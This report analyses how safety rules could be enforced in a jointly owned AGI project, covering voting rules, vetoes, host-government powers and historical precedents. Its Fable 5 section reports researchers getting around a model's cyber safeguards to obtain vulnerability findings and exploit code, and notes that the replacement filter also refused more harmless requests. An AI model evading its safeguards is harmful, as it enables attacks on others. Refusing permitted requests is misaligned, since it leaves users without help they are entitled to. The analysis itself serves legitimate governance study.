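# Enforcing AI safety standards inside a shared AGI project: who controls the project and who can check compliance

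## What is a shared AGI project, and what does enforcing a safety standard inside one involve?

A shared AGI project is a proposed joint effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), run by several governments, several AI companies, or governments and companies together, in place of their competing projects. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. No shared project exists. Proponents mostly hope to weaken the race between rival developers, which gives each a reason to skimp on safety, and to keep a very powerful technology from belonging to a single company or state. Merging the developers would not by itself make them careful, so the project would still need safety rules and somebody able to make its staff, contractors and member governments obey them.

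### Kinds of shared project

In a multi-government project, several states oversee one effort. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes one that borrows from the satellite organisation Intelsat. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead describes a project among "bridge powers", which are countries other than the US and China that could build advanced AI together. By doing so, they could keep more of their sovereignty and gain more say in how the world governs the technology.

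In a multi-lab project, companies that would otherwise compete pool their researchers and computing power. The project may be under one government or none. Some proposals involve many countries as well as many companies. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for merging frontier AI efforts into a single highly secure and transparent project to which both would contribute resources.

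Three kinds of participant recur in these designs. The host government has the data centres, staff or contracted companies on its territory. A partner government takes part without being the main host, so its influence depends largely on what the founding agreement grants it. A contractor lab is an AI company that builds the models for the project. The mix of participants affects enforcement. One government that oversees two labs can compare their reports and play them off against each other. In a project with several governments and labs, the labs may be able to do the same to the governments, since a company that dislikes one government's ruling can seek a more favourable one from another.

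Many of these ideas are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five separate concepts behind the name and finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body. It then uses Porter's five forces, a business-strategy method for analysing competition in an industry, to assess which concept would deliver the most value and what coordination each would require.

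Other writing on the subject varies in the same way. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes the argument that an institution like CERN could tackle the scientific problems of AI safety. The think tank CFG uses the label for something closer to industrial policy. Its *Building CERN for AI* takes up European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's call for such a body and treats it as a publicly backed "moonshot" that could transform Europe's technology sector. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already distinguished a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would give countries access to advanced systems, from an AI Safety Project, which would do safety research. It also noted that the safety project could struggle to get adequate access to the models it was meant to study. A body that builds the models itself does not have that problem, but it has others,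 which are the subject here. "Shared project" therefore means only the joint development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and excludes joint safety laboratories that build none.

### What the rules apply to

A safety standard is a rule that a model or activity must satisfy before the project may train, use or release it. Training, use and release happen at different times, and a rule that covers one may not cover the others.

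A training run is the computation, often weeks or months long, in which a lab adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a halt does little if copies are already in several places. Labs also save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, during a run, and staff can test or use them long before training ends.

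Internal deployment means using a model inside the project before any release, most obviously for AI research. A project that kept its strongest models in-house for security reasons might use them almost entirely this way, and a standard that applied only at public release would then hardly apply to them.

For each of these moments, a project could require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people who want to proceed then have the burden of proof. Without a safety case, whoever is worried usually has to prove the danger, using evidence that the developer holds.

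### The five steps of enforcement

Enforcing a standard takes five steps:

1. Someone writes the rule.
2. Someone sees the facts.
3. Someone judges whether the facts amount to a breach.
4. Someone orders a halt.
5. Someone is able to carry the halt out.

This ordering is this report's own, not taken from any treaty or proposal. It is useful because a project can assign each step to a different party, so readers can check who is responsible for each step in any design.

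In a hypothetical project run by a host government, four partner governments and two contractor labs, the council adopts a rule against training any model that can do AI research on its own, because such a model might help build its successors faster than people could check them. (One paper in the Forethought series similarly argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI research and development, and should promote helpful ones such as forecasting.) The council sets the limit at completing half of a fixed set of research tasks without human help.

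Six weeks into a training run, a team at one of the labs tests a checkpoint, and it completes 58 percent of the test tasks. The result is stored on one company's servers, and only perhaps a dozen people know it. It has to reach a checker, a person or body responsible for finding out whether the project meets its safety standards. The checker might be a unit of the project, a government office, or an embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the developer with continuing access to its systems and staff.

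Judging the result is rarely as simple as comparing 58 with 50. The lab replies that some of the tasks had leaked into the training data, so the score overstates what the model can do, and it may well be right. Somebody must decide whether the result counts, whether to repeat the test with fresh tasks, and whether training continues in the meantime. If the council splits on whether to continue training, the default rule determines whether it continues or pauses.

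If the model is judged to have crossed the limit, a body with stop authority, the right to order a halt to a model's training or use, tells engineers to stop. The engineers then have to end the job on the computing cluster, lock down the saved weights and withdraw the checkpoint from colleagues who have begun using it for their own research. If the order ended the training job but left the checkpoint in use, people inside the project would still be using a model with the dangerous capability.

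A party that wants to continue can undermine the standard by controlling any one of these five steps, even if careful people control the other four. If it writes the rule, it can set the limit at 80 percent, or raise the limit when scores come near. If it alone sees the facts, it can run the tests without the tools that would bring out the model's full ability, or delay them until the run has finished. If it judges the results, it can accept the leaked-tasks explanation without ordering a new test. If it has the authority to stop the run, it can call another meeting instead, which has the same effect as a refusal when the default rule lets work continue. If it controls the cluster, it can spend two weeks on an "orderly shutdown" while the last two weeks of training finish.

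All of this can happen without bad faith. An engineer may sincerely think the test is broken, a company may be paid on delivery, and a government may fear that a rival outside the project will build AGI first.

Enforcement works only if every step works, so small weaknesses add up. If each of the five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would work about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Real steps are not independent, because one party often controls several and has the same reason to let the project continue at each. Giving a second body the power to act at a weak step makes that step more reliable. If either of two bodies could order a halt, and each would do so in nine out of ten genuine breaches, at least one would act in 99 percent of them, again assuming that they decide independently. However, a second body would also lead to more unnecessary halts, and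 a member that would profit from delay could cause some of them deliberately.

### Why an owner is not a regulator

The five steps apply equally to a government agency that regulates private AI companies, but the officials who fine a company lose nothing by doing so. In a shared project, the governments that would punish a breach also own and fund the project and want it to succeed. If they fine the project, they move money between their own accounts. If they cancel a model, they destroy something they paid for and may lose the lead over a rival that they joined the project to secure. They can penalise a contractor lab by withholding payment or replacing it, but only to the extent that they can manage without its staff.

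The owners of a project also have an advantage over a regulator, because they can write access to the models into the contracts before work begins. A regulator has to obtain access to a company's models through law or negotiation. Owners can therefore see more of the facts, but they are less impartial because they have a stake in the result.

Whether that exchange is worth making depends partly on competition. Forethought notes that proposals of this kind generally require all frontier development to take place inside the project. If it did, the owners would have no rival to lose to, which would remove one of the strongest reasons for carrying on after a bad test result. But there would also be few experts outside the project able to contradict it. If a large country stayed out, the owners would still be in a race and have a stake in winning it.

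### Where matters stand in late 2026

In autumn 2026, the main diplomatic efforts on advanced AI dealt with accident warnings and outside checks on systems that companies build separately, not with building a system jointly. The United States, which would host the shared project in many designs, has resisted even those checks where they would bind it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping of China urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. At home, Trump has relied on a voluntary accord with the leading companies.

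The closest plan to an international checker is a joint statement that Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched on 21 September, with 22 signatories including themselves. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. It also calls for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and for UN member states to explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre likened the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), so it would inspect AI rather than build it.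 Of the five steps, the institution would write rules and help others see the facts. It could convene states when a model crossed a threshold, but the text gives nobody the power to order a halt. The statement is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times pointed out, and neither the US nor China signed it.

The United Nations took up the idea at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* that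 the summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the most concrete remark about stopping a model when she said that a country buying access to one should be able to cut it off in an emergency. This would end the model's use in that country but would not stop its training elsewhere.

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to open their own dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which Mint's *US-China AI hotline* described. By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun, that the channel was still being set up, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him in *US, China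 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that even the incident channel would first require each country to have a domestic system obliging its companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Such a channel would report accidents after they happened, but neither country would learn from it what the other was training. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that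 relations between the two countries would allow.

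## How do votes and vetoes among governments decide which safety rules hold?

When several governments own a project, a safety rule holds if enough of them vote to adopt it and too few later vote to repeal it. The founding agreement sets how many votes each decision needs. The AGI proposal modelled on Intelsat takes its voting rules from that organisation, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system.

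### How Intelsat's members voted

Intelsat grew out of the US Communications Satellite Act of 1962, which created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules in those agreements. Members invested capital, paid to use the satellites and earned a return on their investment. Each country's vote depended on how much it was expected to use the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The US was the biggest user, and its share rose further, to 60.1%, because the estimate also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

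New members together could hold at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank proportionally as they joined. The US share could not fall below 50.5%. (Cutting a 60.1% share by 17% would leave 49.9%, so either the US started with a slightly higher share or a separate guarantee kept it from falling below 50.5%.) With more than half the votes, the US could pass or block any ordinary decision alone.

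Fourteen important decisions needed the US votes plus a further 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia held 8.5% between them, so the US also needed at least some of the Europeans, who held roughly 31% and could block a decision if they stayed united. If a decision on satellites, the budget, contracts or launches went 60 days without agreement, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5%, exactly what Canada, Japan and Australia could supply. Europe could therefore delay a launch for two months, but it needed one of those three countries to help block it.

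COMSAT managed the system and awarded the contracts to build it. It had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed. A manager usually prepares the options that a board votes on, so the United States probably had more influence than its votes alone gave it.

According to Forethought, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The US may have adjusted its proposals until its allies were content, or allies who expected to lose may have seen no point in voting no. Both would produce the same votes, so the unanimity is weak evidence that the 12.5% rule gave the allies real influence.

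The allies accepted these terms because they were temporary. They expected the American technical lead to shrink, and they obtained a promise of new negotiations, which began in 1969. The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the US vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and took management away from COMSAT after a transition that ended in 1979. By then the US had long since made the choice it cared about most, which was to use geostationary satellites. These stay above one point on the Earth and could serve poorer countries with cheaper ground stations, and Intelsat's covered the globe by 1969.

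### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, adapts these rules to a project called Intelsat for AGI. The note defines AGI more strictly than most writing, as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but they are precise enough to test.

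The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are countries that the semiconductor industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity. The US would receive 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models of their own. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but those on a list of major decisions would need two thirds.

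The US could therefore carry any ordinary decision alone, and nothing could pass against it, because everyone else together holds at most 48% of the vote. A major decision would require 66.7%, so the US would need another 14.7 points from other countries. The eight other founders together would bring it to 67%, a third of a point more than it needs. If any founder with more than a third of a point voted no, the US would need votes from countries outside the founding group.

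That help might be easy to find. A rich state that bought 15 of the 23 points on sale could bring the US to 67% by itself if it voted with the US. The eight other founders could not block the decision even if they all voted no, because they hold 15 points together and blocking a two-thirds vote takes more than 33.3.

Sales to companies could let the US pass every major decision alone. Company shares carry no votes, and if they were also left out of the total, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, once companies had bought the whole 23%. It would reach two thirds as soon as companies held 22 points, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. If unsold shares did not count either, the US could also pass every major decision alone on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%.

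The US would need even less support from its partners if countries in good standing could not vote. The draft treaty in the note's appendix lists a share of the profits among these countries' benefits, but mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership.

| Equity that counts | Points in the count | US share | Points the US needs from others for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, with governments buying the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
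| The same, but countries in good standing cannot vote | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| All of it, with companies holding 23% as permanent abstentions | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7, from the 25 that other governments hold |

Partners have the most influence if company shares stay in the total and count as abstentions. If countries in good standing also had no vote, the US would need 14.7 more points from the other founders, who hold only 15, so almost any one of them could block a major decision. Whether a country such as Canada had a veto or no influence would thus depend on how nonvoting shares are counted.

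The note's summary includes a condition that would remove most of this uncertainty. Besides two thirds of the votes, a major decision would need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which is six of the nine. The US would have to persuade five partners, and any four could block it, no matter who had bought the equity. New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Germany's. However, the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Governments would sign the treaty, not the summary, so a partner's negotiators would have good reason to insist on adding the condition to it.

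### What happens when a vote fails

Whether a high voting threshold makes a project safer depends on what happens when a vote falls short. Suppose nine governments have one vote each and every decision takes six votes. Five of them want to stop a training run and four want to continue it. If the run continues by default, five votes are too few to stop it, but if it needs six votes to continue, it stops.

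A veto favours caution if it can block going ahead, but speed if it can block stopping. Intelsat's agreement combined the two by giving European countries a veto over launches for 60 days, after which the rule favoured launching. That made sense for a satellite network, where delay was the main danger.

The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI lists nine major decisions. Several are decisions to go ahead, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to let a company commercialise the project's intellectual property. If a vote on one of these fails, the project cannot take that step, so partners with a third of the votes, or four founders under the summary's version, could keep a model from the public until they were satisfied with its safety tests.

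The two-thirds threshold also applies to enforcing the project's agreements, where it has the opposite effect. Members with more than a third of the votes can stop the project from acting against a member or contractor that has broken a rule, and the US alone holds more than a third. A project with this treaty would therefore need as much agreement to punish an unauthorized deployment as to authorize one.

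The list leaves out the start of each training run, the size of the run and the tests that the contractor must perform during it. These would therefore be ordinary decisions, which the US could make with its 52%. The US could probably also decide alone on training outside the project. Members may exceed 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that make up a training run, if the project approves and can verify that the model will not learn to automate much of AI research. Approval of such a run is not on the list either, so an American company that wanted an exemption would probably need only its own government's support. The project can also change the limit as the technology advances.

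In the earlier example, a checkpoint completes 58 percent of a set of AI research tasks when the limit is 50. Halting the run takes two thirds of the votes if it counts as enforcement, or a simple majority if it counts as an ordinary decision. The US can block either vote, so the partners cannot stop the run as long as the US wants to continue. They could refuse to deploy the finished model, but the treaty does not define deployment, and the US could argue that the term does not cover internal deployment.

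Partners also have some influence over training because development must follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments to add safeguards as models become more capable, which the members must adopt by two thirds of the votes. This lets partners bargain over the limits before any run begins. Their bargaining position would be strong if training could not start until the policy existed, but the draft does not specify what happens in the meantime. If later changes also took two thirds, the policy would be hard to tighten as well as to loosen. A limit that seemed strict when adopted might be lax two years later, and members with more than a third of the votes could block a stricter one.

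Negotiators could set a different default without changing anyone's share of the vote. They could add the start of every large training run to the list of major decisions, or have permission for a run expire at set points unless a new vote renewed it. Under the summary's condition on founders, any four partners could then stop a run by declining to renew it. Idle data centres are expensive, though, and a government could withhold its vote to win something unrelated, such as a larger share of the contracts. The US would also lose much of the speed that made the arrangement attractive to it.

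### Consultation, member control and mutual vetoes

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership without weighted votes between the US government, its democratic allies and leading AI companies. The US government would notify and consult the others, then decide. Belfield also considers consensus, one vote per country, and a system like those of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where votes depend partly on financial contributions, but argues that the US would be unlikely to accept any of these because each risks either gridlock or the US being outvoted. A member with a 52% share can't be outvoted, though gridlock on major decisions would still be possible. The partners may want gridlock if the decision is whether to release a dangerous model.

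Without votes, the allies in Belfield's partnership would rely on what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. They could settle terms before joining, raise objections afterwards and leave if the US ignored them. Their leaving would hurt the US, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and Britain and Canada have many AI researchers. Belfield also expects that if the project had to explain its plans to allies, it would have to produce and discuss evidence, making it less likely that one leader would take a very risky decision alone.

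Leaving the project is a poor way to enforce a particular safety rule. An ally that objected to one training run would have to give up its whole stake, and the US would know how unlikely that was. Belfield admits that a rival project without the US would be a distant second best for the allies, partly because those in East Asia depend on American military protection. The proposed funding schedule helps the allies more. Members would pay for one generation of computing cluster at a time and decide every year or two whether to build the next. An ally could refuse to pay for the next cluster until the US tightened a safety rule, which would give it some of the power of a vote without a formal right to one.

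In CFG's blueprint for a European-led institution, the member countries keep ultimate control. The first members would be the EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Their political representatives would make up the governing board, and companies could only advise. CFG prefers politicians to scientists or business leaders because it thinks governments would seek influence over such a political technology anyway, and a seemingly neutral board would hide that influence. Two independent boards of experts would advise the representatives.

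The board would approve a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out in advance what safeguards apply once a model passes certain capability thresholds. For example, a model that reached a given level of skill in synthetic biology might require closer monitoring and better protection against theft. The institution's managers would otherwise run its daily work without political interference, much as the director general of the European Space Agency does under its council. CFG proposes this division because governments with a say over individual research programmes might steer money to their own industries.

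Under a framework of this sort, safeguards apply by default once a model crosses a threshold the members have adopted, and a government that wants to avoid them has to win votes for an exemption. Without a framework, the votes are needed to impose safeguards, perhaps during a training run that other governments are eager to finish. The advantage depends on somebody declaring that the model has crossed the threshold. It also depends on which decisions the board regards as strategic, since starting a large training run could count as high policy or ordinary management.

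*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would restrict AI development worldwide rather than set up a shared project. It suggests that a cautious, globally monitored project might be among the conditions for lifting the restrictions one day. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. An Executive Council, with the US and China as its first members, would govern the treaty. Both countries would have to agree to any new measure, and without agreement the existing rules would stay in place. Either country could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body.

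Mutual vetoes suit this treaty because it bans large training runs by default. It prohibits any run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site, and either can refuse. If the two governments cannot agree, large training runs remain illegal. If the same Council controlled a project that was already training a model, vetoes would have the opposite effect, because the work would continue until both governments agreed to stop it.

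Even in the MIRI draft, some vetoes favour faster AI development. The technical body can order a pause if a permitted run shows worrying signs, but either government can veto its decisions, and the text makes no exception for pauses. Its director can also lower the training limits immediately when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so one government could restore the looser limit by withholding approval. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to act fast while the two governments keep final authority. A stricter version would keep emergency limits in force until both governments agreed to lift them. That might be harder to negotiate, because neither government could lift the director's limits on its own.

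### Can any vote bind the largest member?

The main argument for weighted voting is that the United States might accept it. American companies lead the field, and the most likely alternative to a shared project is a project the US dominates, with or without a formal government programme. The US therefore has little reason to join a body where others can overrule it. For this reason, Forethought reserves the partners' influence for the most important decisions, especially those that could let one country or person control superintelligence.

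Intelsat is evidence that such a bargain is possible. The US could have built the satellites alone, and its allies had not seriously pressed it to share control. It shared control chiefly to win influence in the developing world during the Cold War. Intelsat is therefore better evidence that a dominant country will sometimes grant partners a limited vote than that partners can get one by demanding it.

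The other argument is speed. Intelsat's founders signed an agreement only two years after the American law, partly because the US kept the talks small and avoided the United Nations, where it expected poorer countries to demand one vote each and the Soviet Union to cause delays. A majority holder can also act quickly once the project exists. If officials in Washington decided that a model was dangerous, they could halt it without waiting for a board meeting. But acting quickly helps safety only when the US is at least as cautious as its partners.

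Critics can reply that votes do little to restrain a member that could ignore them. In these plans, the member likely to be outvoted under a two-thirds rule would have at least half of the data centres in its territory and most of the leading companies under its law. Governments had less reason to break their promises over satellites. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and expects AGI to be worth far more than either and to have greater military importance.

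MacAskill's plan includes physical safeguards against an American takeover, with kill switches in the data centres and model weights divided among the founders. Allies would also have economic leverage. The US depends on them for AI much more than it did for satellites, and they could withhold chips or the machines that make them, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. Forethought concedes that many of these threats sound far-fetched today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all power over their future. It also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the US.

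That last argument is weaker than it looks. If the US gives up little by granting its partners votes, it may well agree to them, but the votes would also do little to restrain it. The threats would have to be credible when a safety rule stops the US from doing something it badly wants to do, such as releasing a model ahead of China. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan has perhaps the strongest hold over the American chip supply, because TSMC, the company that makes the most advanced AI chips, is there, but it would have no founder's vote to defend.

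A more modest reply is that even an unenforceable vote is better than none. In a purely American project, Britain or Japan would learn about a deployment when it happened. With a vote, they would hear of it beforehand, could ask for the safety evidence, and could object in a forum where the US would have to break a treaty openly to proceed. This is a fair point if the choice is between a shared project and an American one. It is weaker if the alternative is well-regulated private development, because merging the developers would concentrate power that several companies now hold separately. That comparison gives MacAskill the most doubt.

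Timing also weakens the partners' position. The allies in Intelsat accepted a dominant member in return for a later renegotiation, and the 40% cap came nine years after the founding, when the network was already working. The draft AGI treaty is likewise an interim arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The US could therefore keep its 52% throughout the training runs that produce AGI. Forethought notes that American dependence on foreign chipmakers could end once the US owned enough chips to develop AGI, so the partners might have little leverage left by the time they could bargain for more votes.

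## What can the host government do whatever its partners vote?

A host government that loses a vote on a safety rule still polices the data centres on its territory, decides which foreigners may work in them, and can change the laws that apply to their operators. In most designs for a shared project, the host is the United States. MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's computing power there. Belfield suggests putting all of it there, with American security agencies responsible for the buildings, networks and staff vetting.

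### The host's powers under its own law

A host's most basic power is jurisdiction, the right to make and enforce law over people and property on its territory. A court can order a company to hand over test results or end a computing job, and police can enter the building if the company refuses. Founding treaties often protect an international organisation's premises and officials from such orders. But in these projects a contractor lab would build the models, and its offices and engineers would stay under ordinary law unless the treaty protected them too. Host law can also help safety. For example, ITER, the fusion project in France that seven members own jointly, must satisfy the French nuclear regulator.

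Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical information to foreigners. US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A British engineer in a Texas data centre could therefore need a licence to open a file that an American colleague can open without one. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement overnight by sending a company a private notice called an "is informed" letter. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

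If the host government runs the vetting for security clearances, it can control who enters the building. Belfield writes that staff at many sensitive government sites may need to be citizens, or even native-born, and to have no close friends or family in hostile countries. They must also answer questions about their finances, drug use and sex lives, and get permission to attend a conference abroad. A project that wanted to keep foreign spies from stealing its models would need similar rules. Partners could then vote for an independent checker, only for their nominee to still be waiting for a clearance when the training run finished. To prevent this, the founders could agree in the treaty to accept one another's vetting. This would be easier among the Five Eyes countries, which have long shared intelligence.

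The main emergency procurement power in the US is the Defense Production Act of 1950. As Belfield explains, it works mostly by making companies fill government orders before any others. The US could order computing time, and the contractor would have to supply it before running tests that partners had requested. The US could also claim chips that the project had meant for a cluster in Japan. The Act would give the US priority over other customers but no ownership rights.

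Finally, the host could seize the project. Belfield thinks the government is unlikely to formally nationalise the AI companies, because paying the market price would cost trillions of dollars and taking them without payment would meet fierce legal and political opposition. American courts can also undo a seizure. When President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. But a training run can finish in two months, so a ruling could come too late to stop it. If American guards already protected a data centre, the government could seize it by giving them new instructions.

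### The Fable 5 order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

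The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work, because every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and, like Anthropic, an interested party, described the danger as far more serious. According to his account, as summarised in law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

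The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the order's legal basis. Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter citing two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

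It is doubtful whether either provision covers ordinary use of a model. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights or the code. Commerce itself explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

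The order lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

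Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests. The US therefore came out of the dispute able to see more of what the company was building, while its allies, which had lost access for nearly three weeks, gained no comparable promises. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026) argues that officials had not seriously considered the effect on allies, because they chose export controls as the strongest tool available for a domestic problem. The US can also get what it wants from a company without issuing an order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners.

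A shared project's partners would have some protection that Anthropic's foreign users lacked, because no treaty had promised those users access. Before paying for anything, partners could write a right of access into the founding agreement and ask the US to exempt project staff from its export rules. If the US then issued an order like the one in June, it would break a promise to several governments.

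In other ways, the US could shut out a shared project's foreign staff more easily than it could Anthropic's customers. The order to Anthropic also cut off Americans, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A secure project would know the nationality of everyone who used its models, so the US could exclude foreigners while Americans kept working. The US would probably also have a stronger legal position. Harvard Law Review notes that access to the weights, unlike access to a chatbot, probably counts as a release of technology, and many of the project's engineers would need the weights for their work.

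The June order, which stopped a model from being used, shows that a host can halt a deployment, or shut partners out of one, within hours and without asking them. This power could be valuable if the host noticed a real danger before its partners did. But the order is not evidence that the host could force a lab to continue a training run that the partners had voted to stop.

### How Britain lost its place in atomic research

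Britain lost its access to the shared atomic bomb project even though it had a formal agreement with the host, the United States. Britain had started work on a bomb in 1941, under the code name Tube Alloys, a year before the American Manhattan Project began. At a conference in Quebec, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt decided to pool the two efforts (International Churchill Society, 2023). They signed the agreement on 19 August 1943, and it took effect the same day (UK Parliament, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*, 1943).

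Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) states that the United States had taken on far more of the expense because building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over the project's most important decision. Britain never tested the veto, because it consented in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan.

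A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the work from Washington. The agreement provided for full exchange between scientists working on the same problems. But it let the countries share knowledge of how to design and run the big plants only under special arrangements approved by the Committee, and only where sharing would help finish the bomb sooner. The plants were in the United States, so Britain's rights were weakest for the knowledge it would most need to build its own.

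At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration, for both military and commercial purposes, should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. A US State Department paper quotes that promise and then describes a "new orientation" in relations after the Japanese surrender. The American general Leslie Groves and the British minister Sir John Anderson drafted a replacement for the Quebec Agreement, and the Committee discussed it in late 1945. The American chairing the discussion called the draft a preliminary working paper, according to minutes published by the US State Department.

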